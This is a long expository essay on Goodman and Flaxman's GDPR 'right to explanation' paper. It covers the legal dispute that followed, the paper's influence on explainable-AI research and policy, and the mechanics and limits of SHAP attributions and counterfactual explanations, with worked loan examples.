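# Goodman and Flaxman's "Right to Explanation" Paper and Its Influence on Explainable AI and Policy

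## What the paper claimed and whether the GDPR supports it

*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* is a short paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two researchers at the University of Oxford, who presented it at a machine learning workshop in 2016 and published it in *AI Magazine* in 2017. It concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, which the EU adopted in April 2016 and which has applied since May 2018. Goodman and Flaxman told machine learning researchers that this law would in effect give people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them, for instance when a bank's software rejects their loan application. The claim spread quickly among researchers, journalists and public bodies, but lawyers soon disputed it. The dispute is over whether a company must give a rejected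 applicant the reasons for her rejection or only a general account of how its software works.

### The provisions at issue

The GDPR's numbered articles create rights and duties. The numbered recitals in the preamble give the legislators' reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but recitals are not legally binding by themselves. Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose data an organisation processes, and the controller is the body that decides why and how to process that data.

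Article 22 gives the data subject a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. A controller may still make such decisions when a contract requires it, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let her get a human to intervene, put her point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not list an explanation among these minimum safeguards.

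Article 13 requires a controller to give people information when it collects data from them, Article 14 requires the same for data it gets from elsewhere, and Article 15 lets people request the information themselves. If the controller makes decisions covered by Article 22, all three articles require it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing.

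Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", wording that does not appear in any of the GDPR's articles.

### The argument

Goodman and Flaxman read Article 22 broadly, arguing that it could prohibit many algorithms then in common use, including those behind recommendations, credit and insurance scoring, and online advertising. They concede that on the surface the GDPR merely repeats the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which it replaced, but they argue that it has more force. A regulation applies directly, whereas a directive takes effect only through the national laws that implement it. The GDPR also allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and covers companies outside the EU that process the data of EU residents. The magazine version adds a list of remedies,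 including compensation and the right to have a non-profit organisation bring a complaint on a person's behalf.

Goodman and Flaxman then argue that where Article 22 permits an automated decision, it requires safeguards but describes them in little detail. Articles 13 and 14 entitle the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. They write that this requirement raises the question of what it takes to explain an algorithm's decision. They move on to that technical question after spending very little time on the legal step from a duty to inform to a right to an explanation.

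Goodman and Flaxman propose a minimum standard for explanation. They argue that nobody can explain an algorithm unless a human can articulate and understand the trained model, and that an adequate explanation must at least give "an account of how input features relate to predictions". With such an account, people could tell whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan when the applicant belongs to a minority, or which features affect its predictions most.

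Many models are hard to explain. Standard machine learning looks for correlations that predict well, whether or not they are causal. Goodman and Flaxman use the researcher Jenna Burrell's list of three barriers to transparency: companies conceal their methods, most people cannot read code, and optimisation over many variables does not match the way humans reason. They think Article 13 partly addresses the concealment, and Article 12, which requires intelligible communication, addresses the lack of technical literacy. The mismatch with human reasoning remains, and its extent depends on which algorithm the designer picks. Linear models are easy to interpret but can represent only simple relationships. Support vector machines and Gaussian processes can represent much richer ones but are harder to interpret. A random forest combines the predictions of many separate models, which makes it difficult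 to trace how it reached any one result, and deep neural networks are perhaps the hardest to interpret.

Goodman and Flaxman therefore argue that the law creates a need for methods that make models interpretable. They point to one promising line of work, which measures how strongly each input influences the output of a model that the investigator can query but not inspect. In the other half of the paper, on discrimination, they use a simulated lending example to reach the same conclusion.

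Goodman and Flaxman call these difficulties "good problems to have" and do not mean them as a complaint about regulation. They cite evidence that irrelevant factors sway human judges and lenders, and they expect that algorithms, properly applied, can be more transparent and fairer than the people they replace.

The paper's abstract describes a user who asks why an algorithm made a particular decision about her, but the standard in the body, an account of how inputs relate to predictions, concerns the model as a whole. Much of the later dispute was about whether explaining a particular decision is different from explaining the model.

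### How the wording changed

Goodman and Flaxman made their claim more cautious as they revised the paper. In the abstract of the first version, posted online in June 2016, they wrote that the law "will also create" a right to explanation. By the third version this was "will also effectively create", and in *AI Magazine* it became "may also effectively create". The magazine abstract also limits the right to decisions that "significantly affect" the user, which is closer to the threshold in Article 22. The article doesn't explain the change from "will" to "may".

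Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, found that Goodman and Flaxman's legal basis for the right also changed between versions. The first version relied on Recital 71, while the later one drops the recital from this argument and relies on Articles 13 and 14. Selbst and Powles presume that the change was made because recitals are not binding.

The first version also mistakenly printed Article 11 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, a separate law on data protection in policing and criminal justice, as the GDPR's article on automated decisions. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit certain automated decisions, and it bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. The GDPR's Article 22 has no equivalent ban on such profiling. The magazine version prints the correct article.

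### The case against the right

The best-known reply came from the same university. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that the GDPR gives people only a limited "right to be informed". They posted a preprint in January 2017, before the magazine version of Goodman and Flaxman's paper appeared, and attacked the sentence saying that the law "will also effectively create" a right to explanation.

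They begin by separating two kinds of explanation. A system explanation covers the general logic, purpose and expected consequences of a decision-making system; a decision explanation covers the reasons and individual circumstances behind one outcome. They also distinguish explanations by timing, before or after the decision. Their example is automated credit scoring:

| | System explanation | Decision explanation |
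|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The types of data and features that the system considers, what the score is for, and how lenders may use it, for example to set an interest rate | Impossible as a rule, since there is no decision yet; a fully disclosed simple or linear model may allow a prediction |
| After the decision | The same information | The applicant's own score, the data that counted in her case, and the weight of each item |

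Wachter and colleagues understand the popular claim to be that the GDPR guarantees what is in the bottom right cell. They look for a legal basis for such a guarantee in three places.

They start with the safeguards in Article 22. They grant that Recital 71 would require an explanation of a specific decision after it was made, if the recital were binding. But the recital is the only place in the GDPR that mentions such a right, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in a 1989 case that a recital may help to interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". They also argue from legal certainty that authorities should not fine a company for neglecting a duty that no article states.

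The drafting history supports them here. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to explanation. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed one, in nearly the words of the present recital, as part of the binding article that later became Article 22. The Council, which represents the member states, moved the phrase to a recital in its 2014 draft, and the final text kept it there. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the legislators left the right out of the article on purpose.

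Selbst and Powles call this history inconclusive. They point out that negotiators made and rejected many proposals, and that the phrase may have been left out of Article 22 because other articles already dealt with information. The second point has some force, because the drafts are good evidence that Article 22 does not itself spell out a right to an explanation of a decision, but much weaker evidence about Articles 13 to 15, which have their own wording.

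Wachter and colleagues next consider the notification duties in Articles 13 and 14, the basis that Goodman and Flaxman eventually settled on. A controller has to give notice around the time it obtains the data, before it makes any decision, so at that stage it can explain only how the system works, not a particular decision. These articles also refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3, which contains the safeguards, so in their view nothing in the text joins the notification duties and the safeguards into a single right.

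The right of access in Article 15 is harder for them to dismiss, because a person can use it after the decision. They argue that it still yields only a system explanation, because its wording matches that of the notification duties and the phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They also draw on experience with the 1995 directive, which already gave people access to the "logic involved". Germany's implementing law gave people a right to learn the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision and a separate right of access to the logical structure of the processing. Legislators would hardly have needed both if access to the logic already included the reasons. German courts also ruled that the credit bureau SCHUFA could keep its scoring formula, weights and comparison groups secret when people sought details of their scores.

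That evidence is uneven, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. The German court found that SCHUFA had made no automated decision because a human took the final step, so it did not rule on how much of the logic an automated decision-maker must disclose. The Austrian data protection commission once said that access could extend to the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets and the facts of each case.

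The SCHUFA cases also exposed a limit that would remain even if people had a right to have individual decisions explained. Articles 15 and 22 apply to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. On a strict reading, a company could avoid these rules by having an employee sign off on the computer's result.

Despite the article's title, Wachter and colleagues thought that courts might yet derive a right to an explanation of a decision from Article 22, since a person can hardly contest a decision she does not understand. They also thought it plausible, but unlikely, that courts would derive one from the right of access in Article 15.

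### Replies in defence of the right

Selbst and Powles try to supply the argument that Goodman and Flaxman had rushed. They argue that Articles 13 to 15, read plainly, create a right to explanation, whatever one calls it, and that Recital 71 only supports this reading. The text requires *meaningful* information, which must be meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training. They propose a functional test, under which she must learn enough to use her rights, for example to tell whether she has a claim for discrimination. Beyond that minimum they want flexibility, because a fixed rule, such as a duty to list the main factors in every decision, might exclude complex models that a controller could usefully explain in another way.

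Selbst and Powles also dispute the distinction between system and decision explanations. Once trained, most models are deterministic: the same inputs give the same output. Anyone who has a complete explanation of the system and knows the applicant's data can therefore work out her result before the bank announces it. If that is right, the timing argument about Articles 13 and 14 fails too. Selbst and Powles acknowledge that systems with random outputs might one day be useful, and the text generators now in wide use normally work that way.

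The argument is sound for a complete explanation of the system, but neither side believes that the GDPR requires one, and a partial explanation can leave an individual decision unexplained. Selbst and Powles themselves give the example of a summary of how much each feature matters on average, which explains a good deal to a typical applicant and nothing to an unusual one. They answer that the unusual applicant has her own right to meaningful information, which the summary fails to satisfy. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but it depends far more on the word "meaningful" than on the determinism of models.

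Selbst and Powles have the stronger argument about the word "meaningful". The 1995 directive referred only to "knowledge of the logic involved". The GDPR's drafters added "meaningful", and Wachter and colleagues never analyse what the addition requires. Selbst and Powles also point out an inconsistency. Wachter and colleagues dismiss Recital 71 as non-binding, but rely on other recitals to argue that trade secrets could heavily curtail the right to be informed.

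Selbst and Powles criticized both papers by Oxford authors. They argued that Goodman and Flaxman asserted a right to explanation without defending it and overlooked Article 15. They also argued that Wachter and colleagues defined the right so narrowly that they could deny it while granting people an explanation of the system under another name. Selbst and Powles worried that defendants in the first court case would cite only the title of the Wachter paper.

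Another defence focuses on whether people can understand the information they receive. In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, Malgieri and Comandé (2017) argue that the problem with complex algorithms is their lack of "legibility" for the individuals concerned, and observe that some machine learning systems may be unintelligible even to the controller that runs them. The original argument did not address this need for individuals to understand. Goodman and Flaxman had asked whether a human could understand the trained model, but a borrower who cannot understand the model is not helped by an engineer's ability to do so.

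### Doubts about the remedy

In *Slave to the Algorithm*, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale (2017) questioned whether a right to explanation was worth so much effort, arguing that such a right in the GDPR was unlikely to be a complete remedy for algorithmic harms. They found the law restrictive, unclear and even paradoxical about when any such right arises. They also doubted the premise linking the legal and technical halves of Goodman and Flaxman's paper, that research on interpretable models would produce what the law requires. The explanations computer scientists have developed may not be "meaningful information" in the legal sense.

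They thought explanation could be useful. According to *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR*, a summary by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, they favoured explanations centred on the individual's case over explanations of the whole model, and thought testing a system's inputs and outputs was more promising than publishing its source code.

A year later, Edwards and Veale were less worried about the technical obstacles. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they wrote that useful information about an algorithm's logic is easier to produce than many people assume, but that this increases the danger of a "transparency fallacy", in which people get the illusion of a remedy. Individual privacy rights have long put an unreasonable burden on the average person, who has to learn of a right, invoke it and then act on the answer. This criticism holds even if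 Goodman and Flaxman were right about the law.

### What the regulators said

The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities, issued draft guidelines on automated decisions in 2017 and a final version in 2018. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how regulators intended to interpret the law. Their central advice, quoted in a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2018), is that companies should find simple ways to tell people the rationale behind a decision, or the criteria used to reach it, without necessarily explaining or disclosing the full algorithm.

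Each camp could find support in what the Working Party wrote. Selbst and Powles noted that the draft described Article 15 as offering general oversight "rather than a right to an explanation of a particular decision", which is close to the position of Wachter and colleagues. But the same draft said that people can challenge a decision only "if they fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". In the final version, the Working Party asked for information full enough to let the person understand the reasons for the decision. It was firmer on the loophole for human involvement, which had to be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

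That left the law unsettled for years. The participants agreed that Recital 71 could not create a right by itself and that people subject to solely automated decisions were owed some account of the system. They disagreed about whether "meaningful information" included the reasons for an individual decision, and no court with authority over the whole EU had ruled on it. Cotogni (2024), in *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making*, still described the existence of the right in the GDPR as a matter of much discussion. The Court of Justice took up the question in a case about an Austrian credit check and ruled in 2025. Loredan (2026) writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right.

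## How researchers and policymakers used the paper

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. From 2016 onwards, they could motivate their work by writing that European law demands explanations of algorithmic decisions and citing Goodman and Flaxman, and this became a standard way to open a paper. Little else in these papers depended on the legal claim, since the methods and experiments would be the same without it. Researchers therefore had little reason to check it, which helps to explain how a contested claim could circulate for years.

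Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, gives a partial measure of how often XAI papers cite Goodman and Flaxman. Jacovi collected 5,199 XAI papers in December 2022 through Semantic Scholar, an index that assigns each paper to a field and oddly classified Goodman and Flaxman's as mathematics. Their paper received 1.0% of the citations that XAI papers in mathematics made to others in that field, which placed it joint third, behind two classic works of statistics. The figure excludes citations from computer science, where most XAI research appears. Because of its classification, the paper is also missing from Jacovi's list of the law papers that computer scientists in XAI cite most, where "Accountable Algorithms" ranks first with 44.4% of the citations.

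### What researchers took the law to require

Nine works, chosen by hand because they are prominent or recent, illustrate how the claim changed. Zachary Lipton presented "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" at the same 2016 workshop as Goodman and Flaxman, and wrote that new EU regulations propose a right to explanation for people affected by algorithmic decisions. No lawyer had yet disputed that claim. Early in 2017, "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning", by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, listed the right to explanation, along with safety and non-discrimination, among the things a system may have to provide in addition to accuracy. It cited Goodman and Flaxman but did not mention the objections that Wachter and colleagues had posted weeks earlier. By November Doshi-Velez was writing with lawyers, and their paper, *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez,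 Kortz and colleagues, 2017), cited Goodman and Flaxman together with their critics and called the right "debated".

Two widely read surveys from 2018 described the right to explanation differently. Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues wrote that the GDPR introduces the right "to some extent" and that legal scholars disagreed about its scope. Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada presented it as a part of the GDPR that AI systems would have to comply with, and did not mention a dispute in that passage.

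*GDPR Anti-Patterns* (Shastri, Wasserman and Chidambaram, 2019), a guide for designers of large computer systems, stated the claim more strongly. It listed "making unexplainable decisions" among the practices that the GDPR prohibits and cited Articles 15 and 22 as the governing provisions, though neither article contains such a ban. Its real-world example was software that courts use to predict reoffending, a tool best known from the United States, where the GDPR does not govern the courts.

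The three recent works are more careful. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, call the right to explanation controversial and treat some explanation as necessary for contesting a decision. The seven works they cite on the controversy do not include Goodman and Flaxman's. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, start from the right to contest a decision and argue that people already have legal claims to some of the evidence they would need. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, contrasts narrow and broad readings of the right to explanation and defends a broad one, under which someone refused a loan must get a legal justification as well as a technical account.

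All three papers are about law and explanation, so their authors almost certainly knew about the dispute. They are weak evidence of how ordinary papers that propose a new method treat the subject in their introductions. Górski complains that many papers on explainability still overlook the right to explanation that the EU has since written into the AI Act. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) called it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires every AI-based decision to be explainable.

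### From a legal duty to a particular method

Even if the law requires an explanation of each decision, a given XAI method is needed only if it produces the kind of explanation the law requires and no simpler option, such as a model that people can read directly, is available.

Feature attribution is a good test because it comes close to what Goodman and Flaxman asked for, an account of how input features relate to predictions. An attribution method scores how much each input contributed to the output. SHAP, a widely used method, bases its scores on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction. Suppose a bank refuses any loan applicant whose predicted risk exceeds 0.5. The average predicted risk is 0.30, and one applicant's is 0.62. SHAP might assign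 +0.20 to her low savings, +0.15 to her short time in her job and −0.03 to her age, which add up to the difference of 0.32.

The loan applicant can learn from the scores which facts counted against her, but not whether the bank was entitled to use them, whether the model was right about her, or what change would have got her the loan. Counterfactual explanations are meant to show her what change would have been enough.

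Different explanation methods may give different scores for the same decision. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person. One version of SHAP gave a large share to the first of the twelve inputs, while another method, DiCE, put the most weight on the ninth. There is no mathematically unique way to divide a complicated model's output among its inputs. LIME, a popular method, examines how the model behaves close to the applicant's own data, whereas SHAP compares her with a reference population, so changing that population can change the scores. This matters little to an engineer looking for bugs, who can try several methods. But a bank that expects a complaint has an interest in choosing the method whose answer is hardest to challenge, and the applicant can't tell whether it has done so.

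Freiesleben and colleagues find a further problem that would remain even with an honest bank. They separate recourse, where the applicant accepts the decision and wants to know how to do better, from contestation, where she thinks the decision is wrong. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a *larger* loan would have raised her chances. That offends common sense, and she might offer it as proof that the model is faulty. But it shows only that the model's estimates are off somewhere in the neighbourhood of her data. The bank can reply that its estimate for her actual application is sound. Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should move a bank by its own standards:

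- other models, as well supported as the bank's, disagree about her;
- the bank holds wrong information about her, and the right information would change the result;
- some fact that the model ignored would overturn the decision.

Attribution scores alone provide none of these, but a list of the data behind the scores would at least let her spot a wrong entry.

Lawyers who have looked at such explanations share some of these doubts. State and colleagues approached about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, of whom nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The specialists took the role of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations of loan refusals by a random forest trained on German credit data. They rated the global version of SHAP, which averages the scores over many people, as unclear and of no use for contesting a decision. Yet this version shows which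 features play the largest role in prediction, one of the questions Goodman and Flaxman said an explanation should at minimum answer. The specialists were evenly divided on whether a customer could use the local version, which scores one person's case, to contest a decision, and most thought it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Nine respondents are too few to settle the matter, though they are the kind of readers the legal argument is about.

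How damaging this is depends on what a person needs to contest a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues ask for grounds that should reverse it. Someone who only wants a human to look at the decision again needs less, and a rough lead may be enough. One of the specialists remarked that customers with a local SHAP explanation would "know where to further inquire".

The law may not require methods for explaining complex models. Górski notes that lenders often choose simple models because their own staff find them easier to work with, and anyone with some training can read the weights of a logistic regression directly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations added after the fact are unsuitable wherever the two sides have opposing interests, and that a legislator unwilling to trust the company should forbid black boxes in those cases. Goodman and Flaxman treated the legal demand as an opportunity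 for research on explaining complex models, but it could equally be a reason to avoid them.

### The half about discrimination

In the other half of their paper, Goodman and Flaxman consider what the GDPR's limits on the use of sensitive data, such as race, health or religion, mean for algorithms. On a minimal reading, the limits cover only inputs that state a sensitive fact outright. They conclude that this would be ineffective, because a postcode can reveal race. On a maximal reading, the limits also cover every input that correlates with a sensitive one. They conclude that this would be infeasible, because a postcode may also carry legitimate information about the risk of default, and in a large dataset nearly anything may correlate with something sensitive. They mention consultants who told a conference of actuaries that shopping records and similar data could predict a life insurance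 applicant's health about as well as a medical examination.

Removing inputs would also not fix what Goodman and Flaxman call "uncertainty bias", which arises when the data include few members of a group and the decision-maker is risk-averse. In their simulation, they repeatedly generated samples of 500 white and non-white people, all with a 95% probability of repaying a loan. A logistic regression estimated the repayment probability for each group, and the lender approved applicants only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 90%. White applicants were always approved, but no non-white applicants were approved when they made up less than 30% of the population.

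A short calculation shows where the 30% comes from. Logistic regression works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting. A probability of 95% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, and the 90% threshold to ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.197, so the estimate has 0.747 to spare. For a group of n people, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(n × 0.95 × 0.05), and the interval reaches 1.96 standard errors below the estimate. It clears the threshold when

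1.96 / √(0.0475n) < 0.747,

which requires n to be at least 145. That is 29% of 500. With 50 non-white people in the sample, the lower end falls to about 84%.

In the calculation, the result depends on the number of people in a group, and only indirectly on their share of the sample. A minority making up 3% of a sample of 5,000, or 150 people, would pass. In a sample of 200 split evenly into two groups of 100, the lender would typically refuse everyone. Collecting more data on the minority or using a less cautious rule removes the bias.

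Goodman and Flaxman want explanations that humans can understand because discrimination is complex. Their own example fits that conclusion badly. The model predicts the same average chance of repayment, 95%, for both groups, so an explanation of how its inputs relate to its predictions would show no effect of race. Applicants are refused because of the width of the interval and the lender's rule about it, so an explanation would have to cover that rule.

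Economists had studied a similar mechanism earlier. Goodman and Flaxman cite a 1977 article by Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain on statistical discrimination in labour markets, which analysed how risk-averse employers may disfavour workers whose ability they can measure less reliably. The XAI works of 2016 and 2017 described above cited Goodman and Flaxman for the right to explanation, not for this simulation.

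### Journalists and public bodies

The press covered the paper within weeks. In July 2016 Cade Metz wrote about it in *Wired*, under a headline that predicted a "huge clash with Europe" over artificial intelligence. That year the AI researcher Francesca Rossi made the same claim about the GDPR as the paper in a briefing for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee.

British bodies were also interested in explanation, but did not simply adopt Goodman and Flaxman's reading. In a May 2018 report on algorithms, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called a right to explanation a key part of accountability, but described the GDPR's provisions on it as non-binding, much as Wachter and colleagues had said of Recital 71. In 2020, the data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office) and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance on explaining AI decisions,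 a project that went back to a 2017 government-commissioned review of the AI industry.

Policy documents seldom cite XAI research. *MAIR* (2021) matched 196 policy documents against a large archive of AI preprints and found that 37 cited at least one. Only seven cited papers in its network of XAI research. They made 23 such citations in total and tended to cite papers that were already influential. The study does not name Goodman and Flaxman's paper. Its method misses informal references, and officials may pick up ideas from newspapers or advisers without citing anyone.

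In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) read documents from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom published since 2018. They call the argument over the GDPR the first major discussion of whether people are owed explanations of algorithmic decisions. They also found that policies often rely on coarse notions of explanation, partly because there is no consensus on what makes one valid. In the EU, the Commission's expert group made "explicability" a principle of trustworthy AI in 2019, but the Commission's 2020 White Paper barely discussed explainability.

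### How much credit the paper deserves

The timing of the boom in explainable AI is weak evidence that Goodman and Flaxman's paper caused it. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a study of keywords, found a shift towards the term "explainable AI" around 2018 and noted that the GDPR took effect that year. Jacovi found that XAI grew fastest outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021. A workshop paper from the middle of 2016 can hardly account for much of that year's growth. If the law contributed to the later changes, that would be evidence of the GDPR's influence rather than the paper's, since companies and researchers could read the regulation themselves.

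Explainable AI research also had origins independent of the paper. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues posted LIME in February 2016, before the EU had adopted the GDPR, and presented it as a way to decide whether to trust a model's predictions. In Jacovi's collection, the LIME paper is the computer science work that XAI researchers in that field cite most. DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced its XAI programme in August 2016 for soldiers and analysts who would have to rely on AI systems. Goodman and Flaxman cited a 2012 paper on making models interpretable and described the subject as "becoming an active area of research". Their first audience, at a workshop on interpretability, already worked on the subject.

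Others made the same legal claim, including Rossi and, in 2016, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. Goodman and Flaxman themselves wrote in an early version of the paper that the 1995 directive already contained a right to explanation. Their paper added a short statement of the law in machine learning terms, a list of model types and a research agenda. It was more convenient for computer scientists who needed a legal reference than a regulation of 99 articles, which probably explains much of its citation record.

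## Counterfactual explanations as an answer to the legal demand

Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the three scholars who had denied that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, still thought that people should get explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed a kind that organisations could offer whatever the law required. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In their example, a bank tells a loan applicant that it refused her because she earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have accepted her if she had earned £45,000. They wanted organisations to give such explanations on request for any automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human had taken part in it, so that the narrow scope of Article 22 would no longer matter.

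Wachter and colleagues write that a person might want an explanation to understand why she got a decision, to find grounds for contesting it, or to learn what she could change to get a better result next time. They argue that the GDPR does little for any of these aims, and that none requires an account of the model's internal logic. A bank can compute a counterfactual from its own model and give the applicant only that, so the bank keeps its trade secrets and the applicant does not have to understand a neural network.

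Wachter and colleagues list Goodman and Flaxman among seven works on the right to explanation in their first footnote. They add that the right, though not binding in their view, had connected data protection law to the older problem of explaining algorithms. Goodman and Flaxman thus helped start the debate that the proposal was meant to get past, but they did not supply its method. For that, Wachter and colleagues point to a study by David Martens and Foster Provost, who looked for words whose removal would change how a program classified a document, and to research on tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it.

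### How the method works

The bank leaves its trained model as it is and searches for an imaginary applicant who is as similar as possible to the real one but gets the desired score. In mathematical terms, it looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant's data, x′ is the imaginary applicant's data, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, and y′ is the score the real applicant needed. The squared term measures how far f(x′) is from y′, d measures how much x′ differs from x, and λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to d. If λ is small, the solution may be to leave the data unchanged, even though the score misses the target. The bank therefore solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough. The search can also stop at an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues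 run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

To compute d, the bank has to compare changes in different units, such as euros of income and years in a job. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median distance between people's incomes and the median income. A change therefore counts as small if people in the data commonly differ by that much. Extreme values affect the MAD less than they affect the standard deviation. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones tends to produce answers that change only one or two features.

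Suppose a bank uses the formula

score = 0.3 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 10 scores 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. She needs either 10 more income or 5 less debt. If the MADs are 10 for income and 4 for debt, the first change costs 10/10 = 1 and the second 5/4 = 1.25. Doing half of each costs 1.125. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of €40,000.

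The same example shows why λ has to rise. For any λ above 50, the best answer raises income by 10 − 500/λ. At λ = 100, the imaginary applicant earns only 5 more and scores 0.45. At λ = 5,000, she earns 9.9 more and scores 0.499, so the bank only has to round up.

Now suppose that debts vary more among the bank's customers, so that the MAD for debt is 8. Paying off 5 is then a distance of 5/8 = 0.625, and the bank tells the applicant about her debt instead. The advice changes because other customers' debts vary more, even though the model and the applicant's own finances are the same.

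### The two experiments

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on two small neural networks. One predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Models trained on these data are known to be biased against black students. For five students, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have needed to be different for the model to predict an average grade.

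With a plain squared distance, the search gave absurd answers. It treated race as a number that could be 0.3 or −1, and when the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, it raised one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4. Dividing by the MAD kept the grade-point averages unchanged, and that student, who was white, would have needed an LSAT score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. The two black students would have needed both a higher LSAT score and to be white, which exposed the model's bias.

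The other network estimated the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. Wachter and colleagues asked what would give each woman a risk score of 0.5. For one woman, the answer was that she would score 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test were 154.3. She cannot simply set her insulin level, so this explanation is more useful as a description of the model than as advice to her.

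Both experiments used short tables of numbers. Wachter and colleagues warned that in images the search tends to find changes too slight for anyone to see, and such changes explain nothing. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) later adapted counterfactual explanations to generative AI.

### Counterfactuals, attributions and justifications

A feature attribution can emphasize a different feature from the one in the applicant's counterfactual. Suppose the bank's average customer earns 40 and owes 8. In a formula this simple, SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the applicant's distance from the average. She gets −0.10 for income and −0.04 for debt, so income counted most against her. Yet if the MAD for debt is 8, her counterfactual changes only debt. Both explanations are accurate, but the attribution is based on how she differs from the average customer,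 while the counterfactual is the smallest change that would get her approved.

Neither gives her the legal justification Górski calls for. To give one, the bank would have to explain why it considers people who score below 0.5 too risky and why it may lawfully judge her on her income and debt.

American credit law, by contrast, has long required lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that these reasons show people which factors dominated the decision, including factors they cannot change. A counterfactual that identifies the easiest change may hide such factors, and may leave people believing that the outcome was under their control.

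### What counts as a small change

Barocas and colleagues also object to the way the method measures distance. The spread of values in a lender's data sets an arbitrary exchange rate between features. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders could advise the same person differently. An applicant cares about how much money, time and effort a change would take, which varies from person to person. A lender could find this out only by learning about her health, family and plans, which would intrude on her privacy. The lender also has its own interests, and if the applicant could qualify for loans at several interest rates, it might describe the route to the most profitable one. Barocas and colleagues want lenders at least to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's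 interest.

Wachter and colleagues had called their distance measure a sensible first choice, to be refined for each use. Later experiments suggest that it is hard for researchers to refine it on users' behalf. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 people pairs of ways to get a refused loan approved. In each pair, one option was closer by the standard measure, and the other was closer after the researchers weighted the features by how hard they thought each was to change. Participants chose the option closer by the standard measure about 64% of the time, so the researchers' weights matched their preferences less well than no weights. Participants also disagreed with one another. Of five features, one participant ranked credit score second and another ranked it last.

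In a larger study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues modeled each person's choices using individual weights and limits on acceptable changes. The model predicted people's choices with 84% accuracy. The loans were imaginary, so nobody had to earn more or pay off a debt, but the result supports Barocas and colleagues' argument that a lender has to ask the applicant in order to give useful advice. Researchers are still working on how to do this, for example in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026).

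### Acting on the advice

Even a well-chosen counterfactual describes a different set of facts, not how to bring them about. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays €10,000 more, but has to borrow €4,000 for a car to get to work. Her score is now 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.28 = 0.42, and the bank refuses her again.

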